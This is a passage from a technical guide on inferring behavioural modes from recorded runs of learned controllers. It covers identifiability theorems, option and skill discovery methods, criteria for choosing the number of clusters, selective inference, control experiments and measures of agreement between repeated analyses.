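A model is **identifiable** if no two versions of it predict exactly the same data. Without this property, two analysts with unlimited recordings could arrive at different modes and both be right. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, proved it for switching models in which each mode predicts the next state with Gaussian noise, under two main conditions:

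- Any two modes must differ, for at least some current state, in the mean or the spread of the next state. Their distributions of starting states must differ too.
- These means and spreads must be analytic functions of the current state. Polynomials are analytic, as are neural networks with certain smooth activation functions, but anything with a kink or a jump is not.

The data then determine the number of modes and the dynamics of each. They also determine the transition matrix if each switch depends only on the current mode and the switching probabilities don't change over time. The numbering of the modes is arbitrary. Coasting may be mode 1 in one fit and mode 2 in another, so the analyst has to match up the labels before comparing the fits. When the continuous state is also hidden, the data determine it only up to an affine transformation, meaning that its axes may be stretched, mixed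 or shifted. A hidden variable that seems to measure speed in one fit may therefore be a blend of speed and height in another.

The 2023 theorem requires switching that does not depend on the continuous state. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues removed this restriction in 2026, but recovering the switching rule requires further conditions. Somewhere in the state space, every mode must be more likely to continue than to end. Each mode must also have some history that is clearly more likely under it than under the others. If *K* modes are equally likely at first and the chance of leaving a mode is at most *ε*, a mode becomes more likely than all the others combined after a single step that is more than (*K* − 1 + *ε*)/(1 − *ε*) times as likely under it as under any other. With three modes and an *ε* of 0.02, the factor is 2.06. A longer history or a lower chance of leaving can make up for a smaller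 difference in likelihood. The switching probabilities must also be analytic, which rules out a sharp threshold such as braking whenever an obstacle is closer than 2 metres.

*Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) extends this line of work beyond Gaussian noise. But Balsells-Rodas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify such assumptions on real data where the hidden variables are unknown. The theorems also assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. In practice, training can leave the model using only some of its modes.

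When a controller with no memory and smooth activation functions moves a body with smooth physics, a single smooth function maps each state to the next, apart from noise. This is a switching model with one mode, so the theorem implies that unlimited data would reveal only one mode. If the analyst allows only linear dynamics, the fit will return more modes, but these are pieces of an approximation, and their number depends on how accurate the approximation has to be. An operator may still find five simple rules easier to use than one complicated function, but identifiability can't show that the network contains five distinct modes.

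### Options

Modelling the actions instead of the motion separates the controller from its body. Formally, an **option** consists of:

- a start set *I*, the states in which it may begin
- a sub-policy π(*a* | *s*), the probability of each action *a* in state *s* while the option is running
- a stopping rule ψ(*s*), the probability that it ends on reaching state *s*

A drone's landing option might start anywhere within 10 metres above the pad, descend while correcting for wind, and stop with probability 1 on touching the ground. Researchers originally used options to speed up learning, because an agent that can choose "land" as one action has fewer decisions to make. Recorded runs contain only states and actions, so an analyst looking for options in them has to infer which one was active at each step, just as one infers the mode in an HMM.

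Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, do this with a method called DDO (discovery of deep options). They assume that each run came about as follows:

1. A selector looks at the state and chooses an option.
2. The option's sub-policy chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state.
3. The option stops with the probability given by its stopping rule. If it stops, the selector chooses again. Otherwise, the same option continues.

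DDO has no explicit start sets, because the selector can learn not to choose an option where it doesn't work. The selector, the sub-policies and the stopping rules are all neural networks, which DDO fits with the same forward and backward passes as an HMM. These passes give the probability that each option was active at each step, that it had just started, and that it carried on to the next step. DDO then adjusts the networks to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeats. As in Policy-Guided K-means, the physics drops out of the calculation, so the curve of Mountain Car's hill wouldn't by itself create extra options.

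CompILE (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) also gives each segment a sub-policy, but it draws the segment's length in advance from a Poisson distribution rather than deciding at every step whether to stop (*Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, 2022). With a mean of 20 steps, Poisson lengths have a standard deviation of about 4.5, compared with 19.5 for an HMM mode with the same mean, so CompILE suits subtasks of similar length. It also requires the number of segments in each run as an input, which an analyst searching for unknown modes usually can't provide.

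### One option for everything, or a new one each step

Maximising the likelihood does not determine where one option should end and the next begin. Suppose that in some state a controller goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. A single option that never stops can copy these probabilities exactly. So can a pair of options, "always left" and "always right", that stop after every step, if the selector picks "always left" 70% of the time. The same is true in every other state, so both descriptions give the recorded actions the same probability, though neither is informative about modes. Many divisions between these two extremes fit equally well.

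Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, add a cost for the length of the description. Their method, LOVE, asks how much information it takes to transmit the sequence of options in a run, when the receiver already knows the sub-policies and stopping rules. A common option needs a short code and a rare one needs a longer code, so the average cost per run is

code length = (number of segments per run) × (entropy of the option labels).

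LOVE minimises this while keeping the likelihood above a threshold. One of its tests used sequences of coloured video frames instead of actions. Each sequence contained six patterns of three frames, all yellow, all blue or all green, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The entropy of one choice of pattern is 1.055 nats, which gives these code lengths:

| Segmentation | Segments per sequence | Entropy per label (nats) | Code length (nats) |
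|---|---|---|---|
| A new segment every frame | 18 | 1.055 | 19.0 |
| One segment per pattern | 6 | 1.055 | 6.3 |
| One segment per sequence, with a label for each of the 729 possible sequences | 1 | 6.33 | 6.3 |
| One label for everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The description-length penalty clearly rules out a new segment every frame. Using one label for everything incurs no penalty, but it fails the likelihood requirement because the receiver can't predict the next colours from that label. The remaining degenerate answer, a separate label for every whole sequence, scores the same as the correct one. LOVE avoids it by limiting the number of labels. Penalising the length of the options' descriptions would also work, since 729 options take longer to describe than three, but Jiang and colleagues leave that for future work.

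In the experiment, LOVE found the boundaries between patterns with an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for VTA, a model trained only to maximise likelihood. The two fitted the data about equally well, so comparing their likelihoods would not have shown which had the better boundaries.

*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) uses a similar objective to merge short segments into longer, reusable ones. The benefit depends on the task. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) found that LOVE's options cut the experience needed to learn a grid-world task to about 0.02% of the original amount, but only to 73% for a small Rubik's Cube, whose solutions have much less repeated structure.

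Compression also runs into the problem of the single smooth function. In LOVE's main test, the recordings left out the agent's instructions about which object to collect next, so the option labels had to supply that information. If a controller has no memory and the recording includes all its inputs, one sufficiently flexible option reproduces every action, and the shortest description has one mode. To get more modes, the analyst has to limit how complicated each option may be, for example by allowing only linear sub-policies. That limit helps determine the number of modes, so any report of the modes should include it. A recurrent controller is different because its memory can act like an instruction that is missing from the recorded states.

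### How well the boundaries match known ones

Boundaries are easiest to judge when the correct ones are known. Jiang and colleagues made 2,000 recordings of a planner collecting three objects in a grid world, and counted a boundary as correct if it fell between one object and the next. Precision is the share of found boundaries that are correct, recall is the share of correct boundaries that were found, and F1 combines the two.

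| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| DDO, minimum length of 3 steps | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| VTA, minimum length of 3 steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

DDO has perfect recall because it reached the degenerate one-step solution, which puts a boundary at every step. Its precision of 0.19 means that about one step in five was a true boundary. Forbidding short options removed that solution but didn't lead to the correct one. The comparison is a fair test of the likelihood objective, but less so of DDO itself, because Jiang's team fitted DDO with VTA's procedure instead of the original one.

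DDO had looked much better in its original test, on recordings of eight surgeons operating a robot. In that test, 72% of its boundaries had exactly one expert annotation in a 300-millisecond window around them, compared with 14% for random guessing. But this measures only precision, so a method that found a few obvious boundaries and missed the rest could score well. The recordings were also of people, and the behaviour of a surgeon who has learned a procedure as a series of named steps may divide more cleanly than that of a trained network.

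CompILE placed segment boundaries much more accurately when it was trained with labels. Kipf and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm that touched three targets in turn, and gave it the number of segments. It placed 62% of the boundaries at exactly the right step, and 99.5% when they also supplied the identity of each target during training. The network could therefore represent the correct boundaries, but the unsupervised objective wasn't enough to find them reliably. In their grid world, CompILE labelled segments mainly by where the agent went, although the tasks were defined by the type of object. Policy-Guided K-means did the same with its numbered balls.

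Recent work on robots has clearer measures of success. *RoboAtom* (2026) separates errors in the boundaries, labels and sequence of skills. Temporal F1 matches segments by overlap alone. If a true grasp covers timesteps 101 to 150 and the method marks 111 to 160, the two segments share 40 of the 60 timesteps they cover together, an overlap of 0.67. Skill F1 also requires the right label, and an edit score counts missing, extra or substituted labels but ignores their timing. To use either of these two scores on unsupervised modes, the analyst first has to match the arbitrary labels to the known ones.

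Few of the recent unsupervised results come with such strong evidence. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) found sensible boundaries as a gripper approached a bowl, picked it up and put it down, but supports this with pictures of example segments rather than a score. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) found split points that closely matched the known lengths of subtasks, but its first stage uses weak supervision. A later stage pushes all runs of the same task towards the same segmentation, so some of the consistency across runs comes from the method itself.

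Harvey and colleagues come closest to the problem of analysing a learned controller. They recorded 500 Minecraft episodes from a trained network that played from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, and often wandered or repeated itself. Their method segmented the images without using the actions, then looked for repeated sequences of segments. For example, it would shorten the labels ABCABD to RCRD, where R stands for AB and might represent collecting wood and then making a workbench. The method performed better overall than CompILE and another method, even though both received the actions and the correct order of subtasks. But the correct answers came from events in the game, such as a block of stone entering the inventory, so a good match shows that the method can find stages of the task, which may not be modes of the network.

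Other recent papers describe where segmentation tends to fail:

- **Pauses and contact.** *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (2026) warns that a pause doesn't always mark a new subtask, and that changes of speed are poor clues when a robot is in contact with an object, because the movements are short and noisy.
- **Small variations.** *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that similar behaviours can get different codes because of minor differences in the input. It groups the codes afterwards, using how often one follows another and how similar they are.
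- **Appearance.** According to *SkillPlug* (2026), skills learned from robot demonstrations often remain tied to what the scene looks like. A change of lighting or background could then look like a change of mode.
- **Predefined skills.** *TacUMI* (2026) rejected unsupervised clustering for a cable-mounting task, on the grounds that it might divide the task inconsistently when people had already defined the steps.

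### Skills trained to be distinguishable

The term "skill discovery" also covers methods that don't start from recorded runs. The best-known example is DIAYN (*Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), which trains a new policy without any task reward and gives it a skill number *z* as an extra input. On simulated robots, different values of *z* came to produce different behaviours, such as walking and jumping.

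DIAYN maximises

*I*(*S*; *Z*) + *H*(*A* | *S*) − *I*(*A*; *Z* | *S*),

where *S*, *A* and *Z* are the state, action and skill. *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and *H* is entropy. The first term rewards skills that an observer could recognise from the states they visit. The second rewards varied actions. The last discourages skills that differ in their actions but not in where those actions lead.

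During training in *ELSIM* (2020), the agent picks a skill at random and follows it. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict the skill from the resulting states, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill. With four skills, the reward is ln 0.25 = -1.39 if the discriminator assigns them equal probability, and -0.11 if it assigns 90% to the correct one. The agent therefore learns skills that are easy to tell apart.

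Later methods changed what makes two skills count as different. *ComSD* (2023) points out that an agent can make its skills recognisable without exploring much, so it adds an incentive to visit more states. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses methods that tie a skill to the change from one state to the next, so two skills can pass through the same state if they leave it in different directions.

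None of these methods can reveal the modes of a deployed controller, because they train a new one. If DIAYN discovers jumping on a robot's body, then the body can jump, but the deployed controller may never do so. The controller may also have behaviours that these methods fail to discover. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DIAYN tries to avoid visiting the same state with two skills. Real modes often share states. For example, a controller may be either coasting or accelerating at 4 m/s.

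Parts of the method are still useful for analysing recorded runs. An analyst can train a discriminator to guess the proposed mode from the state and test it on new runs. If the discriminator does no better than chance, nobody could recognise the mode from a single state, although a longer stretch of the run might reveal it.

DIAYN keeps the term *I*(*A*; *Z* | *S*) small, but it is worth measuring here because a large value shows that the mode helps to predict the action even when the state is known. For a memoryless controller with a fixed action for each state, the term is exactly zero, because the state already determines the action. For a recurrent controller, a clearly positive value suggests that the mode reflects something in the network's memory. Suppose that a model predicts 70% of actions correctly from the state alone and 95% when it also knows the mode. The extra 25 percentage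 points are evidence for the mode only if its label comes from earlier steps, because a label based on the current action would already contain information about the action being predicted.

Trained skills can also serve as planted modes. The analyst can switch the skill number at known times, record the run without recording the skill number, and check whether a segmentation method recovers the switches. This test is fairly easy because training has made the skills as distinct as possible. A method that fails it is unlikely to find subtler modes in a controller not trained to have them.

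## Choosing the number of modes and checking that any exist

Clustering returns groups from almost any recording, so the analyst has to choose the number of modes and check whether the data support separate modes at all. If they don't, the right number is one. Many popular scores can compare three clusters with ten but can never select a single cluster.

### The silhouette score

The **silhouette score** measures how well separated the clusters are. For each row, *a* is the mean distance to the other rows in its own cluster, and *b* is the mean distance to the rows of the nearest other cluster. The row's score is

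(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the overall score is the average over all rows. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for rows on a border.

In the earlier example, 40 rows are at position 0, 10 at position 5 and 10 at position 11. If the two small groups share a cluster, a row at position 5 is on average 3.16 from the rest of its cluster and 5 from the large group, so its silhouette is 0.37. The average silhouette over all 60 rows is 0.85. Merging the groups at 0 and 5 instead gives an average of 0.82, and keeping all three groups separate gives 1, so the average is highest with the correct number of clusters, three.

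However, the silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, because *b* requires another one. Data without gaps can also score quite well. Points spread evenly along a line score 0.63 when cut into two equal pieces and about 0.52 when cut into many. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, tested many such scores on small artificial datasets. The silhouette was highest at four clusters for evenly spread points and at three for a single bell-shaped cloud.

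### Held-out likelihood

Models that assign probabilities, such as Gaussian mixtures and hidden Markov models, allow a different check, **held-out likelihood**, which is the probability that a fitted model gives to runs not used to fit it. Adding modes can't lower the best likelihood on the fitted runs, because a model with six modes can always copy one with five. But an extra mode that has only fitted noise will usually lower the likelihood on held-out runs.

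The analyst should hold out whole runs, because a random split of rows would leave a near-copy of almost every held-out row in the data used for fitting. Suppose that, on ten held-out runs, a second mode raises the log-likelihood by an average of 40 nats per run, with a standard error of 8, and a third raises it by another 3, with a standard error of 5. The data then support two modes but not a third.

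This method can return one mode, but only if one mode of the assumed shape fits well. A single bell curve fits evenly spread points badly: its log-likelihood is 0.18 nats per row lower than that of the true flat distribution, or about 880 nats over 5,000 rows. Extra bell curves recover some of that, so held-out likelihood will be higher with several modes even though there are no groups. The same happens when several linear modes approximate one smooth rule, so the comparison should include a single flexible model, such as one neural network that predicts the next state or action. If it predicts held-out runs as well as five linear modes do, the runs give no reason to prefer five modes.

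### Comparing with data that have no groups

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the clustering with one of data known to have no groups. Their **gap statistic** works as follows:

1. Cluster the data for each candidate *k*, and take the logarithm of the sum of squared distances within clusters.
2. Do the same for many random datasets without groups, usually points spread evenly over a box that covers the data.
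3. Subtract the real logarithm from the average random one. The result is the gap for that *k*.
4. Choose the smallest *k* whose gap is at least as large as the next one minus its standard error.

The table shows how this works for points on a line. The first dataset has two equal bell-shaped groups, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 10 apart. The second has one such group.

| Data | Change in *k* | Fall in logarithm, data | Fall in logarithm, evenly spread points | Change in gap |
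|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 1 to 2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | +1.9 |
| Two groups | 2 to 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| One group | 1 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

The gap statistic correctly gives two clusters for the first dataset and one for the second. Schubert also found that it gave one cluster for a single bell-shaped cloud.

The gap statistic is less reliable for recorded runs, because it compares the data with points spread evenly over a box, and smooth movement doesn't fill a box. A steady gait traces a loop through the state space. Cutting a circle into 16 equal arcs divides the within-cluster sum of squares by 78, while cutting a square into 16 smaller squares divides it by only 16. The gap is therefore much larger at 16 clusters than at one, even though the circle has no breaks.

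A unimodality test checks whether the distribution of a single measurement has one peak. The dip test, for example, measures how far the distribution is from the nearest single-peaked one. Such a test is useful if the analyst chose the measurement in advance, but its result can be misleading when the movement is smooth. If a joint follows a sine wave, the distribution of its angle has two peaks, because the joint moves slowest at the ends of its swing.

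### Three robots and two criteria

The follow-up by Yasui and colleagues shows how much the choice of score matters. Their original method, which minimised transition entropy (the uncertainty about the next cluster), didn't give consistent phases for Ant, a four-legged robot, or Walker2D, a two-legged one. They blamed transition entropy, which rewards staying in a cluster, and the use of states alone, which can merge similar postures that lead to different movements.

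They therefore added the action, the next state and the next action to each row, which gives HalfCheetah 46 columns instead of 17. They kept UMAP and Ward's method but replaced transition entropy with a score called **external concentration**:

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (1 − *P*ᵢᵢ) max *P*ᵢⱼ,

where *w*ᵢ is cluster *i*'s share of the rows, *P*ᵢᵢ is the share of its transitions that stay in it, and max *P*ᵢⱼ is the share that go to its most common successor. The score is 1 if the robot leaves every cluster after one step and always goes to the same next cluster. The ten HalfCheetah clusters from the original analysis score about 0.81.

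The two criteria can give opposite results. Suppose a controller has two modes and stays in the current one on 99% of steps. The transition entropy is −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056 nats, which is very low compared with the maximum of 0.69. The external concentration is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is almost the worst possible score.

Yasui and colleagues compared the old and new methods on five 1,000-step runs from each robot. They also measured rotational regularity, which is close to 1 if the jumps between clusters all circle the centre of the map in the same direction.

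| Robot and method | Clusters | Silhouette | Rotational regularity | External concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, old | 6.0 ± 0.0 | 0.474 ± 0.033 | 0.371 ± 0.146 | 0.174 ± 0.031 |
| Ant, new | 10.3 ± 1.9 | 0.422 ± 0.025 | 0.670 ± 0.292 | 0.462 ± 0.062 |
| HalfCheetah, old | 8.0 ± 1.8 | 0.665 ± 0.046 | 0.614 ± 0.206 | 0.775 ± 0.099 |
| HalfCheetah, new | 7.7 ± 2.0 | 0.693 ± 0.055 | 0.756 ± 0.191 | 0.846 ± 0.054 |
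| Walker2D, old | 6.3 ± 0.9 | 0.543 ± 0.060 | 0.403 ± 0.256 | 0.007 ± 0.007 |
| Walker2D, new | 12.3 ± 5.3 | 0.493 ± 0.034 | 0.476 ± 0.209 | 0.023 ± 0.025 |

The new method has a higher external concentration on all three robots, partly because it uses this score to choose the number of clusters. Rotational regularity is a fairer test, and the extra columns accounted for most of the improvement in it. Adding them without changing the criterion raised regularity from 0.371 to 0.645 on Ant and from 0.614 to 0.762 on HalfCheetah. Changing only the criterion had little effect on those robots and lowered regularity on Walker2D from 0.403 to 0.352. Walker2D's overall improvement, from 0.403 to 0.476, is small compared with the spreads.

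The method barely determines the number of clusters for Walker2D. It could choose any number from 2 to 20, and picking one at random would give 11 ± 5.5, close to the reported 12.3 ± 5.3. The number for Ant, 10.3 ± 1.9, is more stable but still uncertain by about two clusters either way.

The table's figures are averages over ten seeds, but Yasui and colleagues don't explain whether the seeds change the analysis or the controller's training, which affects what these spreads mean. If the seeds change only the analysis, the same recordings of one Walker2D controller can easily give 7 clusters or 17. If they change the training, some of the variation could be real differences between controllers. The seeds seem more likely to change the analysis, because the paper describes "a policy" for each robot and reuses the settings from the original analysis, which studied one fixed controller.

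The choice also depends on the range of cluster numbers searched. Yasui and colleagues rescale both the external concentration and the number of clusters to run from 0 to 1, then choose the number of clusters at which the two rescaled values differ most. Suppose the concentration is 0 at 2 clusters, 0.3 at 5, 0.5 at 10 and 0.6 at 20, with straight lines in between. Searching from 2 to 20 gives 10 clusters, but searching from 2 to 10 gives 5. Schubert criticises this kind of rescaling. On data with three overlapping groups, a similar rule gave three clusters when the upper limit was 10 and six when it was 25.

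### How the criterion sets the length of a mode

External concentration doubly penalises staying in a mode, because a high *P*ᵢᵢ lowers the first factor and also leaves fewer transitions to the most common successor. A mode that always has the same successor and a mean dwell time of *d* steps contributes 1/*d*² to the score before weighting, which is 1 for a dwell time of one step and 0.01 for ten. By this formula, Walker2D's scores of 0.007 and 0.023 would correspond to dwell times of roughly 12 and 7 steps. Walker2D therefore has the lowest scores partly because its modes last longest, although most operators would expect a mode to last several steps.

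A sticky model favours the opposite, because it gives extra weight to staying in the same mode. If a robot alternates between 200 timesteps of walking and 200 of climbing stairs, with strides of about six timesteps, a sticky model would probably find two modes, walking and climbing. External concentration would favour about twelve, one for each timestep of each kind of stride. Both describe the recording accurately, so what counts as a mode depends on the criterion.

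The analyst should therefore decide how long a useful mode has to last before running the analysis. An engineer studying how the feet land may want modes that last a twentieth of a second, but these would be too short for an operator to use. Reporting dwell time separately from the predictability of the next mode also helps. To measure predictability over only the transitions that leave a mode, the analyst can divide the most common successor's share by 1 − *P*ᵢᵢ. In the example with two modes that each keep 99% of their steps, the dwell time is 100 steps and the next mode is 100% predictable.

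### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

The usual tests are not valid for checking whether clusters differ, for example in the robot's mean pitching speed, because the algorithm formed the clusters to be different. Splitting 100 values from a single bell curve at their mean gives two halves whose means are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. A t-test on those halves gives a statistic of about 13, when 2 is normally enough to count as significant. In simulations without any true groups, Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, found that the standard test wrongly reported a difference 85% to 100% of the time.

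Splitting the data doesn't fix this. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) clustered half of a dataset that had no real groups, assigned each row in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested only the second half. The error remained because the assignment still depends on the values being compared. If the first half puts the boundary between clusters at zero, every positive value in the second half goes to one cluster and every negative value to the other.

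Their solution, **selective inference**, calculates the p-value using only datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true means are equal, without that restriction. To calculate the selective p-value, the analyst moves the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their centres, keeping everything else fixed, and works out at which distances the algorithm would still return them.

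Suppose there are two features, the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1, and each cluster has ten rows. The centres are 1.7 apart, and the algorithm would return the same clusters at any distance above 1.6. The ordinary p-value is exp(−1.7²/0.4) = 0.0007, which looks convincing. The selective p-value divides this by the probability of a distance above 1.6, exp(−1.6²/0.4), and comes to 0.44. The distance between the centres is therefore about what clustering would produce if there were no real modes. If the centres were 4 apart and the algorithm would return the same clusters at any distance above 2.8, the selective p-value would be about one in a billion.

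The test of Gao and colleagues works with Ward's method, among others, and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends it to k-means. Chen and Gao's test works with any clustering algorithm and, unlike the original, doesn't require the amount of noise to be known or estimated. In their simulations, however, it reran the clustering up to 10,000 times for each p-value. If UMAP followed by Ward's method took ten seconds, 10,000 runs would take over a day for one pair of clusters.

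These tests also assume that rows are independent, but consecutive time steps in a recorded run are not. González-Delgado, Deronzier and colleagues (2023) showed in *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* that ignoring this dependence produces false differences too often, and that the problem gets worse with more features. Their version of the test for dependent rows requires knowing how the rows or the features depend on each other. A simpler precaution is to keep only rows far enough apart in time to be nearly independent.

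Even in a valid test, a small p-value is evidence only that two clusters have different true means, not that there is a gap between them. On a smooth loop, the robot's posture differs from one side to the other, so a test with enough data should find a difference between any two arcs. Selective inference can therefore rule out clusters that are only noise, but not clusters that are slices of a continuous movement.

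### Controllers with and without modes

To tell real modes from slices of one continuous behaviour, the analyst can run the same analysis on controllers whose structure is known. A negative control is a controller with one smooth way of operating, so any modes the analysis finds in it are false. For a running robot, a good negative control makes every joint follow a sine wave, because its recordings form a loop like those of a real gait.

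Some results for such a control can be calculated in advance. HalfCheetah's shorter cycle takes about 6.3 control steps. Suppose that a smooth oscillation has the same period, that UMAP draws it as an even circle, and that Ward's method cuts the circle into six equal arcs. Each step then moves 95% of the rows to the next arc and leaves 5% where they were. The following table compares the results with HalfCheetah's under the new method:

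| Measure | HalfCheetah | Smooth oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| External concentration | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Rotational regularity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Silhouette | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The oscillation scores higher than the real controller on both measures introduced by Yasui and colleagues, so high scores on them are not evidence of separate modes. The silhouette is more informative. HalfCheetah's silhouette score suggests its map has gaps, although UMAP or the recording rate could have caused them. The scores for Ant and Walker2D under the new method, 0.42 and 0.49, are no higher than the smooth circle's. Yasui and colleagues reasonably point out that the silhouette favours small numbers of clusters, but a lack of gaps would also explain these low scores.

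One negative control gives only a rough idea of what score to expect by chance. The analyst can instead use 19, varied in stride length and amplitude, and require the real controller to score higher than all of them. If the real controller were another smooth controller of the same kind, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing so.

A positive control has planted modes. For example, the same robot could switch between two sine-wave gaits at times that the analyst knows but doesn't give to the method. If the method recovers the switches easily, the analyst can make the gaits more similar and the dwell times shorter until the method fails. This shows how subtle a mode can be before the method misses it. Without such a test, a result of "no modes" could mean that the method isn't sensitive enough. The analyst can also train a network to imitate each control, to check an analysis of hidden activations.

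### A scripted player in StarCraft

Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, used something close to a positive control. They wrote an expert player for combat scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the aim is to destroy the enemy's command centre. At each step, it follows the first of these rules that applies:

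1. If the centre lane is open and the command centre is undefended, attack it.
2. If there are aircraft, attack the command centre with those alone.
3. If there is a starport, which provides aircraft when captured, and its defenders are weaker, attack it.
4. If the path to the command centre is clear and its defenders are weaker, attack it.
5. If any secondary objective has weaker defenders, attack that.
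6. Otherwise, do nothing.

They recorded 1,000 games each from the expert, a trained network and a player that acted at random. They described each game by the conditions in it and the order of the player's actions, then clustered 900 games from the expert and 900 from the network. They chose the number of clusters using the Caliński-Harabasz score, which compares the variance between clusters with the variance within them. By this score, four clusters were best for both the expert and the network. The table below describes the expert's clusters and the rules that seem closest to each.

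| Games | Typical behaviour | Closest rules |
|---|---|---|
| 245 | Path blocked and no starport. Often takes a secondary objective but usually loses all its units | 5, perhaps then 4 |
| 224 | Stays put, sometimes after taking a secondary objective | 6, sometimes after 5 |
| 224 | Path open. Advances on the command centre | 1 or 4 |
| 207 | Captures the starport, then attacks with aircraft while the ground units wait | 3, then 2 |

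Sequeira and colleagues found a good match between the clusters and the rules, and the last cluster is particularly convincing because it captures a two-stage plan. But the test was fairly easy, because they chose the features partly by looking at the expert's rules and judged the match by reading descriptions and watching replays. The four clusters also can't match the six rules one to one, because one game may use several rules. A stricter test would record which rule the expert used at each step and measure how well a segmentation recovers the changes between rules.

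The trained network's four clusters are harder to interpret. They contain 535, 158, 2 and 205 games, so one is just a pair of unusual games. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the chosen number of clusters can be a good indication of how many strategies a player has. That seems optimistic, because in Schubert's tests the same score chose nine clusters for evenly spread points when up to 10 were allowed, and 20 when up to 25 were allowed.

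The clusters may also reflect the scenarios as much as the players, since the game randomly sets which lanes are blocked and whether there is a starport. The random player would have been a useful negative control, because it chooses its actions in the same way in every scenario. Sequeira and colleagues used its games as a baseline for describing the clusters but did not cluster the games themselves. If those games had also formed four clusters, the scenarios alone could have produced that number.

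## Testing whether the modes are stable

Repeating a mode analysis may produce different modes, even if the method does well on controllers of known structure. Repeating the analysis while changing one thing at a time tests whether the modes are stable. The table lists five things to change, from the weakest test to the strongest.

| What changes | What stays the same | What disagreement suggests |
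|---|---|---|
| The clustering's starting point | The embedding and everything before it | The algorithm gets stuck in different solutions |
| The embedding's seed | The recorded runs and all settings | The map creates some of the groups |
| The sample of runs | The controller, the method and its settings | There are too few runs, or a handful of them decide the result |
| The method and its settings | The controller and its runs | The modes depend on the analyst's choices |
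| The training seed | The task, the training procedure and the analysis | The modes belong to one controller |

Repeating the analysis with a different starting point or embedding seed takes little compute, and many published checks vary nothing else. Zhang and colleagues reported this kind of stability for their learned map. Fixing the seed makes an analysis repeatable, but it hides how much the results vary between seeds.

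To change the sample, the analyst should leave out whole runs and not random rows, for the same reason as with held-out likelihood.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose an analyst clusters the same 100 time steps twice, into two modes each time, and counts the overlaps:

| | Second analysis, mode X | Second analysis, mode Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analysis, mode A | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| First analysis, mode B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
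| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

If X is the same mode as A, and Y the same as B, the analyses agree on 85 steps. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because two random labellings with these totals would agree on about 50.

The **adjusted Rand index** (ARI) corrects for chance, and it works with pairs of steps, so nobody has to decide which label corresponds to which. Masoero, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis*, give the general form of such a correction:

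(observed − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance).

For the ARI, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A group of *n* steps contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 steps contain 4,950.
2. The first analysis puts 2,450 pairs in the same mode (1,225 + 1,225), and the second puts 2,475 (1,485 + 990).
3. Both analyses put 1,825 of the pairs together (990 + 10 + 45 + 780).
4. With randomly shuffled labels, the expected number is 2,450 × 2,475 / 4,950 = 1,225.
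5. The maximum is the average of 2,450 and 2,475, which is 2,462.5.
6. The ARI is (1,825 − 1,225) / (2,462.5 − 1,225) = 0.48.

For two modes of about equal size, the ARI is roughly (2 × raw agreement − 1)², so an ARI of 0.48 corresponds to about 85% agreement, and 0.81 to about 95%. The ARI is therefore sensitive to small timing differences. If a controller alternates between two modes every 10 steps, and the second analysis places every switch one step late, the agreement is 90% and the ARI is about 0.64. With modes that last 100 steps, the same delay gives an ARI of about 0.96.

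A single score also doesn't show how two analyses differ. Suppose the second analysis had split each of A and B into two modes of 25 steps. The ARI would be 0.49, almost the same as in the table, although the second analysis only adds detail to the first. The analyst should therefore look at the overlaps as well as the score.

Rare modes are the biggest worry because the ARI can stay high when one disappears. Suppose a first analysis of 1,000 steps finds two walking modes of 480 steps each and a recovery mode of 40, and a second analysis merges recovery into one of the walking modes. The ARI is 0.92, even though the second analysis has lost the mode an operator would most want to know about.

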